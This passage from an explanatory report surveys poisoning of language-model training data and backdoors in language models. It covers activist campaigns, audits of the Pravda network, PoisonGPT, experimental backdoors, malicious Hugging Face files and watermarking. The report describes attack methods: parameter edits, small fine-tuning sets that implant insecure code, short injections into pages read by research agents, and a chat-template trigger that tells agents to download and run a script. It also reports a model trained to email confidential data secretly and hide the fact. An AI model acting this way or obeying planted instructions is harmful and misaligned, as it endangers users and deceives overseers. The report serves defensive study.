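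Poison Fountain, which feeds crawlers faulty code and prose, began in January 2026. According to Briefly's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them* (2026), a few people in the AI industry started it and asked website operators to add links leading crawlers to the poisoned text. By August, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* described a growing online movement that hopes to make future models too unreliable to be useful.

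Some of the activists' text reaches the crawls and passes the usual filters. But nobody has shown that it affects a trained model, and an effect seems unlikely. Without a trigger, the damage depends on the corrupted share of the data. The 564 documents that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found in Common Crawl would be less than one in a million even if the crawl held only a billion pages. To have an effect, the activists would need far more text, or a developer would have to train on a small collection that happened to contain a lot of it.

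### The Pravda network

The best-known accusation of poisoning is against the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes the training of a multilingual model, reports that the French agency VIGINUM exposed more than 190 of the sites in February 2024, and that the network published over 3.6 million articles that year. The sites only republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned in February 2025 that the sites seemed to be aimed more at chatbots than at human readers, and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

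A month later NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers to relevant questions. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) quotes NewsGuard as accusing the network of infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data", meaning the pages a chatbot looks up while it answers, though many headlines called this the poisoning of training data. A retrieved page is only part of the prompt, so its influence ends when the search engine stops returning it.

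Manipulated search results can be mistaken for poisoned training data. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026) quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked him first among technology reporters at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots repeated the claim less than 24 hours later. The page could not have been crawled, filtered and trained on that quickly, so the chatbots almost certainly found it by searching. Indicator's *How to poison AI research agents* (2026) describes a similar weakness in agents that write research reports. Triedman, Zhang and Shmatikov added as few as 13 words to a Reddit or Wikipedia page that the agents relied on, and the agents recommended products that don't exist.

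Alyukov and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested the accusation against the Pravda network directly. They put 13 questions to four chatbots in four sessions from each of two cities, which gave 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers, but only four of those used the links to support the claim.

All 34 came from ten narrow questions about details that mainstream news hadn't covered, and none came from the three questions about widely debunked claims. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the cause is "data voids", subjects on which a search finds little except the propaganda. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions or its scoring rules, and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it.

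Their average obscures large differences between chatbots. Nearly all the links came from Microsoft's Copilot, which cited the network in almost a third of its 104 answers. The sample was also very small, at thirteen questions. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) describes a much larger automated audit, published in December 2026, that reached a similar conclusion. It found that leading chatbots repeated Kremlin propaganda much less than earlier work had suggested, especially in answer to general questions about Ukraine. When their answers did include the Kremlin's view, more than half also cast doubt on it.

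Other recent audits report higher figures. A study by the think tank Demos, summarised in InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026), examined claims from a single Russian outlet under EU sanctions. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects chosen for their lack of mainstream coverage. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) studied four assistants' answers about the Latvian election.

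| Audit | Subject of the questions | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alyukov and colleagues | Claims on Pravda sites | 416 | 5% supported the claim |
| Demos | Claims from one Russian outlet | 3,000 | About 17% supported the claim, 52% rebutted it |
| GDI | Contested subjects with little news coverage | 256 | 70% (Claude) and 71% (Mistral) repeated contested or false claims |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | Latvian election | 18,263 | Cited hostile-state sources in 34.6% of Russian, 9.8% of English and 4.0% of Latvian answers |

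The rates differ mostly because the studies asked different questions. GDI looked for the worst case, and the figures for Latvia count citations, which may appear in an answer that rebuts the cited page. Still, the pattern fits web search better than poisoned training data. A search returns different pages depending on the language of the question, and Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to retrieval. Demos calls placing false material on respectable-looking sites "RAG poisoning". RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers with the help of a search.

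None of this rules out an effect through training. The effects of poisoned training data would also be clearest on subjects that nobody else writes about, because no honest text competes with it there, so data voids are less conclusive than Alyukov and colleagues suggest. A better test would be to ask the same questions with web search switched off. An even better one would be to train two copies of an open model, one with the network's articles and one without.

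DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports an audit that found the articles in Common Crawl, a source of raw training data, along with signs that language models had ingested them. If 3.6 million articles of 500 tokens each were all crawled and survived filtering, they would supply 1.8 billion tokens, or 0.012% of a 15-trillion-token training set. At a similar rate, Graf and colleagues' largest model kept a shift of only about three percentage points after fine-tuning. TildeOpen's developers thought the risk serious enough to filter Russian-language text by topic, a step they believe no one had taken before.

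Ordinary state media may have more influence than the Pravda network. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media makes up as much as 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur, and cites a 2026 paper in *Nature* by Waight, Yang and colleagues on its influence on models' answers. A government that controls much of what is published in a language can get its text into training data without manipulating web crawlers. Because the text was written for people, whether it counts as poisoning depends on the government's intentions.

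### Demonstrations with public models

Researchers have poisoned downloadable models to show that it can be done. In July 2023 the French company Mithril Security published PoisonGPT, an altered copy of the open model GPT-J-6B. The team edited the parameters directly so that the model named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon, while its score on a standard benchmark changed by only 0.1 percentage points. The team then uploaded the model under the name EleuterAI, one letter short of EleutherAI, the group that made the original. The edit and the disguise both worked, but the attack used no poisoned data, and there is no sign that anybody was harmed.

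In *The Mole in the Model*, Kaplan (2026) trained a small Qwen model to steal pharmaceutical secrets. He fine-tuned it on about 200 invented examples, half of them ordinary conversations about drugs. In the other half, the model responded to confidential research data by sending an email to an outside address, then gave a helpful answer that didn't mention the email. The attack resembles those on coding agents that Minnich and colleagues describe. The email tool was a dummy, and Kaplan calls the model deliberately weak. He recommends monitoring what agents do as a defence, and his company sells software that monitors them.

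Mada's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes a backdoor triggered by the project being edited. Mada added it to five open models of different designs, using a single LoRA adapter for each, and the models behaved normally in other work.

Katie Paxton-Fear's July 2026 test of poisoning an open-weight model got the most attention because it was so cheap. Paxton-Fear lectures at Manchester Metropolitan University and works as a security advocate for the company Semgrep (TechNews, *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人*, 2026). *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reports that the test cost under $100 and took about an hour. *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* (Antipov, 2026) gives the fullest account. Paxton-Fear first taught a model a new style of writing code, which it kept using even when told to stop. Ten training examples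 were then enough to make it regularly write code that could let an outsider run commands on the user's machine. The model did this on unfamiliar subjects too, and larger models were easier to alter than small ones.

The result is plausible, since a few dozen examples were enough in some of the fine-tuning experiments on GPT-3.5-turbo. But Antipov gives no success rate and no comparison with an unaltered model, and language models often write insecure code without being poisoned. He also mentions no trigger. If the model wrote the flaw in response to ordinary requests, it was poisoned but had no backdoor in the sense used here, and a routine security check of its code would have a good chance of catching the flaw.

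### Malware in a model file

Most of the harmful files that criminals put on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, are ordinary malware, though news reports often call them "backdoored" or "poisoned" models. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* explains that downloading a model usually means downloading both its parameters and the code needed to run it, and that some older file formats can themselves run code when opened.

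In March 2024, *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices* (l33tdawg, 2024) reported that the security firm JFrog had found roughly 100 uploads that performed hidden actions when loaded. Most appeared to be harmless proofs of concept. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites JFrog as finding malicious code in 400 models out of more than a million.

HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a more serious case from May 2026, in which the loading script of a fake copy of an OpenAI release installed a program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets from Windows computers. The theft did not involve the neural network itself. The copy reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks the attackers inflated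 that number, and 657 of the 667 accounts that had "liked" the model had names that looked machine-generated.

Five files found in November 2026 come closer to a backdoor. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) reports that the security group malspark scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories. In three of the files, the words "What is" in a user's message made a hidden instruction appear that told any agent with command-line access to download and run a script. The other two had malware attached after the parameters, and the model began every answer with a command that would unpack the malware if the user pasted the command into a terminal. People had downloaded the five files 2,428 times.

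The first three respond to a trigger with a payload because of a rule in the chat template, the short program that formats each message before the model reads it. The rule is a malicious prompt built into the file and is not stored in the parameters, although from outside it looks the same as a learned backdoor. Malspark's tool can therefore remove it by rebuilding a clean file with exactly the same parameters, which would not remove a learned backdoor.

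### The missing case

Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) states that there is "no public evidence" of deliberate poisoning in widely used open-source models. Kaplan looked for signs that any government supplies its country's laboratories with a ready-made backdoor and found none. Carlini and colleagues searched lapsed domains and also found no evidence of poisoning. Some public models, such as the Gaperon family, do contain learned backdoors, but their developers added the harmless triggers for research.

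This absence is only moderately reassuring. Malspark's scan covered every public repository, but it checked only templates and leftover bytes, so it could not have detected a rule stored in the parameters. Scanners for such rules detect some kinds of backdoor and miss others, and nobody has reported running one over the most popular models. On the other hand, criminals have easier options, such as a fake loading script that steals passwords at once from anyone who runs it and requires no model training.

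### Backdoors as ownership marks

Dataset owners can plant harmless backdoors as watermarks, and model owners can do the same to recognise stolen copies of their models. Xu, Wang and colleagues watermarked eleven language models this way in *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024). The watermarks didn't harm the models' normal behaviour and survived LoRA fine-tuning.

A mark can survive in a weaker state than an attacker would accept, because the owner only has to rule out coincidence. Suppose the owner teaches the model secret answers to 20 secret prompts, and an unrelated model would give the right answer to each 1% of the time, independently of the others. If five still work after a thief has fine-tuned the model, the probability of doing at least that well by chance is

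$$\sum_{k=5}^{20}\binom{20}{k}\,0.01^{k}\,0.99^{20-k} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{-6}$$

or about one in 700,000. A success rate of 25% would be a poor backdoor, but it is strong evidence of copying. An owner with only one secret prompt has no such margin against clean fine-tuning, which left little of the backdoors in the LoRAScan tests.

A thief who suspects a mark can also try to remove it with any of the repairs meant for malicious backdoors, which work equally well on benign ones. The owner should register the secret prompts with a third party beforehand, because otherwise the accused can object that a search could find some string that makes almost any model produce a chosen answer.

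Marks in datasets are harder to preserve because their owner controls neither how the data is cleaned nor how the model is trained. A standard quality filter, for example, would have removed the *Winter Soldier* texts.

### What official bodies ask for

The US standards agency NIST provides a shared vocabulary for these attacks in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025). The report distinguishes several types: poisoning that makes a model worse in general, which Poison Fountain attempts; poisoning aimed at particular inputs; backdoors; and direct tampering with a model's parameters, as in PoisonGPT.

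In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and partner agencies in Britain, Australia and New Zealand published voluntary advice called *AI Data Security*. They ask developers to use reliable sources, record where data came from, check files against cryptographic hashes and sign every approved change. They also discuss buying expired domains and timing edits to Wikipedia as ways to poison training data.

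Signatures would help users who check them spot impostors like the fake OpenAI repository, but they wouldn't stop an attacker from poisoning training data by posting a comment on someone else's website before it is crawled.
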